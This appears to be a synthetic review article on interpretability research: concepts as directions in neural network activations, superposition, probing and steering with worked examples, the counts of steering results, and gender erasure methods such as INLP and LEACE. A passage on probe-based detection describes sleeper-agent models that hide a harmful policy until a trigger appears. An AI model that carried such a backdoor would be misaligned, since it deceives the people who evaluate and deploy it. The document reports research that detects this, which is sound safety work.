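# Reviews of research on concepts as directions and subspaces in neural networks

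## What it means for a concept to be a direction

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what those numbers stand for. Much of its work rests on the idea that a concept people can name, such as truth, gender or flattery, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists, somewhat as north is a direction on a map. If this holds for a concept, researchers can measure the concept by checking how far the network's numbers lie along that direction. They can also shift the numbers along it and see whether the network behaves differently.

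The idea became popular through word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". This suggests that one fixed step through the vector space leads from male words to female ones. Interest has since moved to large language models, and the idea is now usually called the "linear representation hypothesis". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

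### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes these lists through a series of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

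Unlike word vectors, activations depend on context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example "Not too bad actually", in which "not too" changes the activation for "bad" but not its word vector. It is therefore reasonable to search language models for properties that no single word has, such as whether a statement is true.

A transformer layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that the activation is a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the sum for layer ℓ. In slightly shortened notation it is

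h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ is the token's initial vector and every other term is the output of one attention part or one MLP. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) After ten layers the activation is the initial vector plus twenty additions.

A layer "reads" from the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers and "writes" to it by adding a vector. That vector stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Layers can avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in the attention part, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features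 into small subspaces and later layers read them. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions.

Because of this additive structure, one could rotate the whole space, adjust every layer's weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So no single number in the residual stream has a special status. If anything there has a meaning, it is a direction or some larger shape, which researchers have to find.

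### Why single neurons are poor units

Inside an MLP, the individual numbers, called neurons, do have a special status, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. A common one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Some neurons stand for one concept, such as those in image networks that respond to curves and little else. Many others respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post reviewing earlier findings, cites a small language model whose neurons fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Studying larger components instead does not help much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that attention heads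 are polysemantic too, and that some representations may span several layers.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. (A feature is a direction or other structure in activation space that supposedly stands for a concept.) In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them using a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

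Features in the pentagon also interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if each has length one, a feature at full strength also produces a value of 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two directions further round. The ReLU removes the negative values, but the positive ones remain and add up when several features are present at once, so the scheme is worthwhile only for features that occur rarely. The trade-off between the number of features and interference improves quickly with more dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

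Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions a model needs to store m possible features when any one text contains at most k of them. If each feature must be recoverable as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice, and they proved that no arrangement can do much better. Features can therefore far outnumber dimensions, but doubling the number that can appear in one text roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. Nonlinear decoding would reduce the requirement to about k log(m/k).

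Whether large language models work like this is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence because they can have other causes. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that a network's random starting values can produce them even when neurons outnumber features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. They add that the standard tools for extracting interpretable features can find such features even without superposition, so the tools' success does not prove that superposition is present.

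### The weak and the strong hypothesis

If features are directions, an activation h is approximately a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature in the text. Concepts combine by addition, and a more intense concept has a longer vector. Only this final combination is linear, and the computation that produces a high α for a feature such as sarcasm can be arbitrarily complicated.

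Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, pointed out that people had been using the term "linear representation hypothesis" for two different claims. The weak form is that networks represent some of their features as directions, and the strong form is that they represent all of them that way.

It is reasonable to expect many concepts to be directions, because most of what a network does is multiply and add. Elhage and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction, while other formats would take several steps. But several studies have found concepts laid out in other shapes, such as the days of the week on a circle, and these findings count against the strong claim that every concept is a direction. Smith separately suggests that a network may know something without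 having any feature for it. A chess program might use a patchwork of heuristics to obey the rule for how knights move, in which case no direction, circle or other shape would represent the rule.

The weak form has held up better. Smith already considered it well supported in 2024, and Sharkey and colleagues cite three kinds of success as evidence for it: linear probes (small classifiers that predict a concept from activations), steering, and sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions without being given the concepts in advance. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is too flexible to be a scientific hypothesis, because anyone defending a claim about "some" features can dismiss any counterexample as not one of those features. They want researchers to specify one model, one place in it, one feature and one set of test data for each claim.

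The reviews' best illustration of why the choice of concept matters is a network trained on records of Othello games. Researchers trained linear probes to tell from the network's activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, and accuracy was only 62 to 75%. When the probes were trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Anyone who had tested only black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

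### Reading, adding, removing and swapping

Even for one feature in one model, "linear" can mean several things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues describe three of them, taken from a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues: the differences within pairs such as king and queen all lie in one subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Experimenters apply such claims through four operations on an activation.

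The first step is to find a direction v. A simple choice is the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Suppose a network's activations have three numbers and the concept is praise. Two texts with praise have activations (4, 3, 1) and (2, 5, 3), which average (3, 4, 2). Two texts without praise have activations (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, −1), which average (2, 2, 0). The difference is v = (1, 2, 2), and its squared length ‖v‖² is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

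Reading the concept means taking the dot product h · v, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The dot products are 12 and 18 for the texts with praise and 7 and 5 for the others, so a threshold of 10.5 separates them. (Dividing by the length of v, here 3, gives the length of the projection of h on v.) A new text with h = (3, 2, 1) gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, just below the threshold for praise. A linear probe works the same way but learns its direction and threshold from labelled examples.

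Adding replaces h with h + αv, where the experimenter chooses the strength α. When the aim is to change behaviour, v is called a steering vector. Lee and colleagues show that adding αv raises the reading by α‖v‖². With α = 1, the new text's vector moves to (4, 4, 3) and its reading rises from 9 to 18, well into the range of praise.

Removing subtracts the component of h along v:

h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

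For the new text, the fraction is 9/9 = 1, so the removal leaves (2, 0, −1), which has a reading of 0. The texts without praise have an average reading of 6, and no text in the example has a reading as low as 0. If the network behaves oddly after a removal, the reason may be that the resulting activation is unlike any it normally processes.

Swapping takes the part of h that lies in a chosen subspace and puts in its place the same part from another input. Write Ph for the part of h inside the subspace and h′ for the other activation, the source. The result is

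h − Ph + Ph′

If the subspace is the single direction v, then Ph is the component that removal subtracts. Let the source be (5, 7, 4), whose reading is 27 and whose component along v is therefore 3v = (3, 6, 6). The swap gives (2, 0, −1) + (3, 6, 6) = (5, 6, 5). The reading is now 27, as in the source, and everything perpendicular to v still comes from the original text. With one direction, a swap is the same as an addition whose strength is determined by the source (α = 2 here). The two differ when the subspace has several dimensions, because a swap then transfers a whole combination of values together.

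Any of these operations may affect more than one concept. Suppose the imaginary network also has a direction for formality, w = (0, 1, 0). Adding v to the new text doubles its formality reading from 2 to 4. Garg and colleagues show that a network can avoid this kind of interference when it reads a feature, because the best direction for reading the feature need not be the direction along which the network writes it. The reading direction for one feature should be close to perpendicular to the writing directions of the others. In the example, (1, 0, 2) still separates the four texts, and adding w does not change the reading along it. Speaking of "the" direction of a concept can therefore be misleading, since a direction that suits a probe may be wrong for steering.

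### Readable is not the same as used

Suppose two networks, A and B, both produce the activations above and differ only in the direction along which their next layer reads those activations. The next layer reads along (0, 0, 1) in A and along (2, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to v, in B.

| Operation on the new text | Activation | Reading along v | What A's next layer gets | What B's next layer gets |
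|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Adding v | (4, 4, 3) | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| Removing v | (2, 0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Swapping along v | (5, 6, 5) | 27 | 5 | 4 |

Praise would be equally easy to read with a probe in both networks, but it affects later computation only in A. In B, the next layer receives 5 and −1 from the two example texts with praise, and the same two values from the two without. Probing could not reveal this difference between the networks because a probe uses only the activations, which are identical in both.

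Lee and colleagues call the two claims formation and use. Formation means that a network forms a representation from which one can read the concept, and use means that the network's later computation depends on that representation. They find that the literature often conflates the two. The mistake is easy to make in real networks because, as Barez and colleagues note, an activation can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept. For instance, a probe that seems to recognise parts of speech may be relying on word frequency. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing should serve only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses.

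For some purposes, it is enough to read a concept from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. The detector was the difference in mean activations between two sets of prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no. Reading along that direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of activation lying so far apart that many directions can separate them. That helps a safety filter, but it also means the detector's accuracy gives no reason to think the model uses this particular direction to determine its behavior.

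Testing whether a network uses a concept requires changing the activation and observing the output, but a negative result is hard to interpret. If removing the concept's direction leaves the output unchanged, the network may never have used the concept, or it may have used a second copy stored elsewhere.

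## What the reviews cover and how they sort the methods

Some reviews of this research cover only how concepts are read from activations, while others exclude studies in which researchers read a concept without trying to change the model's behaviour. Reviews also group the same experiments differently and use different definitions of "feature", so two reviews can describe the same finding in terms that seem to conflict.

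### Reviews from 2022 to 2026

Belinkov's 2022 review covers probing, which language researchers took up in the mid-2010s to find out what grammatical information activations contain. Sharkey and colleagues cite it for two problems that still apply. Probes detect only correlations, and they need carefully chosen data about a well-defined concept.

Three reviews from 2024 cover mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Bereska and Gavves concentrated on AI safety, Rai and colleagues wrote a guide for beginners, and Mueller and colleagues treated the subject as a search for causes. These reviews are now mainly useful as records of what researchers believed when sparse autoencoders had only just begun to work on models with billions of parameters. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed the method's failures and asked whether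 the superposition hypothesis behind it was true or merely useful.

Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review as a list of unsolved problems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined the views of the review's many authors, who do not necessarily agree with everything in it.

Two other reviews from 2025 cover representation engineering, which means finding how a model represents a concept and then altering that representation to control the model. They are *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025). Each group describes its review as the first on the subject, but the two define its scope differently. Bartoszcze and colleagues devote about half of their scheme to reading, and they include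 activation patching, the usual name for swapping activations between inputs. Wehner and colleagues exclude patching and studies that only interpret a model, so their statistics cover adding and removing but provide little information about probing or swapping.

Two reviews from 2026 are broader. Zhang and colleagues organise theirs around locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and then steering them. Barez and colleagues cover work up to mid-2026 and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say many researchers assume it does, but few have tested this. They count research as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to support a causal claim. A probe alone does not qualify, but it can be part of a mechanistic study if researchers then intervene along its direction.

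### One concept in several classifications

Chat models often decline harmful requests, a behavior called refusal. Wehner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. The table shows how the classifications differ by listing where research on refusal belongs in each one.

| Review | Basis of the scheme | Where research on refusal belongs |
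|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | Whether researchers start from the network's parts or from a concept | Starts from a concept if they search for refusal with labelled requests; starts from the parts if they first split activations into many features and then find one for refusal |
| Mueller and colleagues | The unit that carries the effect | With other directions, apart from neurons and attention heads |
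| Wehner and colleagues | The source of information about the concept | Inputs (harmful and harmless requests), outputs (answers that refuse or comply) or unsupervised learning |
| Bartoszcze and colleagues | Reading or control, then the aim | Reading if they only detect refusal; control, with security as the aim, if they change it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Locating or intervening | Finding the direction is locating; adding or removing it is intervening |
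| Barez and colleagues | Whether the evidence is descriptive or causal | Descriptive if a probe predicts refusal; causal if an intervention changes it |

Sharkey and colleagues contrast the methods by what researchers might miss. Those who start from a concept can find only what they have already thought of and defined well enough to label. This is a serious limitation if networks solve problems in unfamiliar ways. For instance, one small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. Researchers had no reason to build a probe for that in advance, and they understood the method only after taking the network apart.

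Starting from the parts has the opposite weakness, because the concept researchers want may not turn up. Sharkey and colleagues describe work by Kissane and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on two kinds of text. Those trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-format text had one. Someone who had used only the pretraining text might have concluded that the model had no feature for refusal.

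Wehner and colleagues divide the methods more finely, into three categories. The first, input reading, includes the difference in means from the worked example. SCANS, a method Bartoszcze and colleagues describe, applies this approach to refusal. It compares activations on harmful and harmless requests and uses the resulting vectors to stop a model from refusing harmless ones.

Output optimisation works backwards from the answers. Researchers choose the answers they want and let an algorithm adjust a vector v, step by step, until adding it makes those answers likely. In symbols, they look for

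v = argmin L(M(h + v))

where M(h + v) is the model's output after the addition and L is a score that falls as the output gets closer to the desired one. The procedure never asks how the model represents refusal in ordinary use. It may therefore find a vector that produces refusals by some route the model does not normally take. Wehner and colleagues cite a result by Wang and Veitch that makes this worry concrete: edits optimised in this way were also very effective at randomly chosen places in the model. An effective edit is thus poor evidence that the concept is located where the edit was made.

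In unsupervised learning, the third category, researchers extract many features first and then work out what each one stands for. Sparse autoencoders are the main example. Another method, deep causal transcoding, searches for small changes in one layer that have large, predictable effects in later layers. With both methods, someone still has to label the features, for example as "refusal", and the label can be wrong. Wehner and colleagues cite Durmus and colleagues, who found that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict what it does when researchers amplify it.

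All three routes can end in a direction in the residual stream. The scheme of Mueller and colleagues would then group them together, because it sorts studies by mediator, the unit through which a cause produces its effect. A study that changed refusal by altering a few attention heads would go in a different group, even if it used the same prompts. This grouping is useful for asking whether directions are the right units to study at all. Sharkey and colleagues say that causal research has not yet produced a standard set of mediators.

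The remaining three schemes separate finding something from changing it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, so a study that reports only one should get credit only for that one. Barez and colleagues warn that even a correctly identified and causally tested mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour, and Wang and Veitch show that control can succeed without correct localisation.

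Bartoszcze and colleagues also classify what is represented. They define a concept as a static property of the model, such as truthfulness or harmlessness, and a function as a dynamic property, such as power-seeking or answering in Spanish. A task is a particular request that the model could complete better if some representation were stronger. By these definitions, harmlessness is a concept and refusing seems to be a function. The distinction is hard to apply because an experimenter might use the same harmful and harmless requests to look for either.

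The two reviews of representation engineering also disagree about how much the techniques depend on linearity. Bartoszcze and colleagues argue that the techniques rest on the linear representation hypothesis, and that if the hypothesis were false, steering one property might unpredictably alter others. Wehner and colleagues treat linearity as one of several assumptions a method can make about the shape of a representation, and they include methods that assume clusters or curved surfaces. In both direct comparisons they found, the nonlinear version of a method controlled the model better than the linear one, but in one of them it also did more damage to the model's general abilities.

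### What counts as a feature

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is causally relevant to a concept and whose activation predicts the concept's presence. Joshi and colleagues (2026), who analyse interpretability as a problem of causal inference, use the word much more broadly, for any subspace.

The two imaginary networks from the previous section show the difference. The direction v predicts praise equally well in both, but later computation depends on it only in network A. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, v can be a feature for praise in A but not in B. Under Joshi and colleagues' definition, every direction in both networks is a feature, including v and directions that don't represent anything anyone could name.

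Each definition has a drawback. If any subspace counts as a feature, finding one is not a discovery, and only the further claims about what it predicts and does are interesting. The stricter definition makes "we found a feature" informative, but researchers rarely know at the outset whether a structure affects behaviour, so they need another word for it until they have tested it. Barez and colleagues do not always keep to their own definition. They write that many features extracted by sparse autoencoders may be "non-causal or illusory", although by their definition a feature cannot be non-causal. Elsewhere they use the more careful phrase "candidate feature".

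Even if a feature passes both tests, it may not be the only one for its concept. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal, which may involve several layers and undiscovered structures.

Other reviewers sometimes avoid the word "feature". Sharkey and colleagues call the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary "latents" because people use "feature" for several ideas, and they say that nobody has yet given it a satisfactory formal definition. Wehner and colleagues call the vector or matrix that a method produces a "concept operator". This term is useful because it distinguishes what researchers compute from the representation in the model, which the computed vector or matrix may describe well or badly.

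The reviews also disagree on what a "concept" is. Wehner and colleagues define it as any "human-understandable feature", so they explain concepts in terms of features, whereas Barez and colleagues explain features in terms of concepts. For Barez and colleagues, a concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts. "Financial institution" qualifies, but the word "bank" does not, because it can also refer to the side of a river. They also allow for concepts that humans have no words for. Probing for nameable concepts would leave these out, which limits how completely it could describe a network.

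### How often steering works

Wehner and colleagues counted results as well as classifying methods. They reviewed more than 130 papers, searching systematically for work up to the end of August 2024 and covering later work less completely. Their counts are the closest these reviews come to a statistical summary of the field.

They first counted how often researchers managed to control a concept, defining success as a significant improvement over the unmodified model. For the seven concepts that appeared in at least five papers, the results were as follows:

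| Concept | Successful experiments |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 17 of 18 |
| Harmfulness | 17 of 17 |
| Toxicity | 16 of 16 |
| Fairness | 11 of 11 |
| Refusal | 10 of 11 |
| Sentiment | 7 of 7 |
| Privacy | 5 of 5 |

Of the 85 experiments, 83 succeeded, a rate that would be surprising in almost any experimental science. Wehner and colleagues advise against taking it at face value, because researchers are less likely to publish failed experiments. The choice of concepts probably affects the success rate too. They think these concepts became popular partly because early, influential papers used them and partly because they seemed well suited to the method.

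A second count, which groups papers by type of concept and includes the rarer types, is less favourable, with 107 successes and 14 failures. High-level behaviour such as honesty had 56 successes and 8 failures. Getting a model to carry out a task had the highest failure rate, with 11 successes and 4 failures. Linguistic style, the content of a text and grammatical features had no recorded failures.

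Doing better than an unmodified model is also an easy test, since people can usually change a model's behaviour by asking. Wehner and colleagues therefore compared representation engineering with three alternatives. Prompting changes the instructions, fine-tuning trains the model further, and decoding methods adjust the probabilities of the next token as the model writes. The table gives the number of papers in which representation engineering did better, equally well or worse.

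| Alternative | Control of the concept (better / equal / worse) | Keeping general abilities (better / equal / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| Decoding methods | 5 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

(In their text, Wehner and colleagues give totals of 24 papers for prompting and 25 for fine-tuning, one fewer in each case than their table adds up to. The discrepancy makes no difference to the overall picture.)

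These figures favour representation engineering by more than two to one, but the method of counting limits what one can conclude. Each paper counts once, whether it reports a narrow win or an overwhelming one. The category is also broad enough to include ReFT, which trains a small added module to produce desired outputs. Wehner and colleagues place ReFT between representation engineering and fine-tuning, so some of the wins over fine-tuning may be wins for another kind of training. Only 35% of the papers reported how the intervention affected general abilities, so the evidence about those is thin.

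The most serious problem with the comparisons is that most come from papers on representation engineering, which Wehner and colleagues caution biases the results in its favour. Someone who proposes a new method has more reason to tune it carefully than to write the best possible prompt to compare it with. Of 87 papers whose aims Wehner and colleagues classified, 60 mainly tried to improve the methods, 22 to apply them and only 3 to evaluate them. Researchers also tend not to publish failures, and 11 missing papers in which prompting won would be enough to bring its comparison with representation engineering level. On the AxBench benchmark, one of the more thorough tests, prompting was better at steering models towards concrete topics.

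Comparisons of methods within the field show the same bias. Several papers report that output optimisation controls models better than input reading, and Wehner and colleagues found none reporting the opposite. They think this is because the researchers who proposed input-reading methods did not test them against output optimisation. In the two comparisons they consider unbiased, input reading did better on the sentiment of a text and output optimisation did better on its topic.

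The difference in means has better support. Seven papers compared ways of calculating a direction from two sets of activations, and the difference in means performed best in six of them, usually followed by the weights of a linear probe. In the seventh, a method called distributed alignment search came first. No other paper tested that method, so it might have performed best elsewhere too. Im and Li also showed theoretically that the difference in means is optimal for moving examples without a concept to where the examples with it lie. However, they found that the same vector caused large drops in performance on examples that already had the concept.

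Wehner and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues, who found that a steering vector that succeeds on average still pushes the model the wrong way on some inputs. Most papers report only the average, which can hide these failures. Most also test a vector on data similar to the data that produced it, which makes the results look better than they would in other settings.

It is also uncertain how far the counts apply to today's largest models. Most of the experiments used models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and 164 of 229 used base models, which, unlike chat assistants, had not been trained on human preferences. Four papers compared models of different sizes within one family and found no clear relationship between size and how easy a model is to steer. Only one of the papers that Wehner and colleagues surveyed, by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, experimented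 on a proprietary model that was then state of the art.

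## Gender in word vectors and text encoders

Early attempts to remove gender from word vectors focused on a single direction, and later work developed a theory of when removal succeeds. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. The same arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The researchers wanted to remove such stereotypes but keep associations that are part of a word's definition, such as the one between "queen" and "female".

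### A direction from ten word pairs

The simplest gender direction is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he". But a single pair is unreliable because words have other meanings. For example, "man" and "grandfather" can be verbs (as in "to grandfather a regulation"), but "grandmother" can't. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "woman" and "man", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John", and looked for what the ten differences had in common.

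They did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Suppose three word pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (2, 0). The squares of the first coordinates sum to 22, the squares of the second coordinates sum to 2, and the products of the two coordinates sum to 0. The first component is therefore (1, 0), and it accounts for 22/24, or 92%, of the variation. PCA usually measures variation around the average of the points, which here would remove what the differences have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this by centring each pair of words on its own midpoint.

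In the real data, one component explained most of the variation among the ten differences, whereas random vectors have no dominant component. The positions of occupations along the difference between "she" and "he" correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped those occupations were (0.51), which is some evidence that the direction matched people's ideas of gender. The positions also correlated with those in vectors that another algorithm had learned from other text (0.81), which suggests that the direction did not depend on one set of vectors.

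Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender by subtracting the component along this direction from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both. The share of the top 150 "she"–"he" analogies that crowd workers judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

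### What survived the removal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) objected in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this procedure mostly hid the bias. Removing one dimension out of 300 has little effect on the distances between most words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original vectors, and used a clustering algorithm to divide their edited vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the edit. They then tested a rival method, which trains new vectors that concentrate gender in one coordinate so it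 can be deleted. With that method, the classifier was still right 96.5% of the time.

Both tests labelled each word by its original position between "he" and "she". They therefore show that one can predict this position from what remains after it is deleted, but the prediction may rely on topics correlated with gender, such as fashion and sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had deliberately preserved associations within such topics. The distinction matters little to someone building a system to sort job applications, because a classifier could discriminate by using either gender or a correlated topic.

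### Removing one direction after another

If one direction is not enough, an obvious remedy is to remove more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every vector, so that this probe no longer has anything to read.
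3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Thirty-five rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns from the data which directions to remove, reduced a linear probe's accuracy in predicting gender from 100% to 49.3% on a set of word vectors. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten differences between hand-picked word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

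However, a small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender from the edited vectors 85% of the time. A nonlinear classifier of the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so the failure of one nonlinear probe does not guarantee that another will fail.

Removing many directions can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. They predicted people's professions from BERT's activations for short biographies, and trained 300 probes to remove gender from these 768-dimensional activations. The profession classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Its gender gap, which measures how differently it recognises the true professions of men and women, fell from 0.184 to 0.095. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*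 (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) later showed that INLP needlessly damages useful information unrelated to the concept.

### When no linear probe can succeed

In *LEACE* (2023), researchers at EleutherAI and other institutions showed that a concept is erased for linear probes if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. "Erased" means that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, including those normally used to train linear probes.

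With a convex loss, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if all classes have the same average activation. Replacing every activation with its class average never raises the probe's average loss, and when the averages are equal, the replaced activations are identical, so the probe makes the same guess for every input. If the averages differ, a probe can beat a constant guess by putting a little weight on the difference.

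The four texts in the earlier example about praise illustrate this. Once the difference in means, (1, 2, 2), is removed, the two texts with praise and the two without have the same average, (4/3, 2/3, −4/3). The four points are now the corners of a parallelogram, with the praise texts at opposite corners, so a curve can separate the two kinds of text but a straight line cannot.

The theorem also explains why INLP needs so many rounds. A trained probe's direction usually differs from the difference in means, so removing it leaves part of that difference for the next probe. A concept with two values needs only one well-chosen direction removed, and a concept with k values needs at most k − 1. The "dozens to hundreds" of gender directions were therefore largely a product of the procedure, at least for linear probes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already seen signs of this in *Better Hit the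 Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), where one round of removing the difference in means worked about as well against linear probes as 35 rounds of INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP did better on one test of stereotyped associations.

Many edits satisfy the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. It first rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. It then removes the directions correlated with the concept and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this amounts to

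r(x) = x − [(x − μ) · a / (δ · a)] δ,  with a = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average of all activations, δ is the difference in means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ, as the simple removal does, but the amount depends on the reading along a different direction, a. It also sets every reading along a to the data's average instead of zero, which avoids the unnaturally low readings in the earlier example.

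On BERT's activations for the biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender probes to chance with a small edit. The profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while its gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for men and women over the whole dataset, so the averages within a profession, such as those for male and female nurses, can still differ. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each INLP probe on people from a single profession.

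*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes the two requirements formally, with one condition for the whole dataset and another within each group that the task defines. It also points out that a linear score can still help rank examples by gender when the averages are equal. Suppose three women have scores of 0, 0 and 3, and three men all have scores of 1. Both averages are 1, yet a man ranks above a woman in two thirds of the possible pairs, and a cut-off at 0.5 classifies five of the six people correctly. A guarantee of equal averages therefore does not rule out detecting gender with a linear score.

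### Erasing nonlinear traces

The LEACE paper expressed doubt that anyone could hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless they knew in detail how the data arose. Later work has improved the trade-off between erasure and damage. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested erasure on the gender of people in biographies and on other attributes, and found that removing even a few dimensions can make a concept much harder to recover. However, strong erasure often meant removing a large subspace, which can make the remaining representation less useful.

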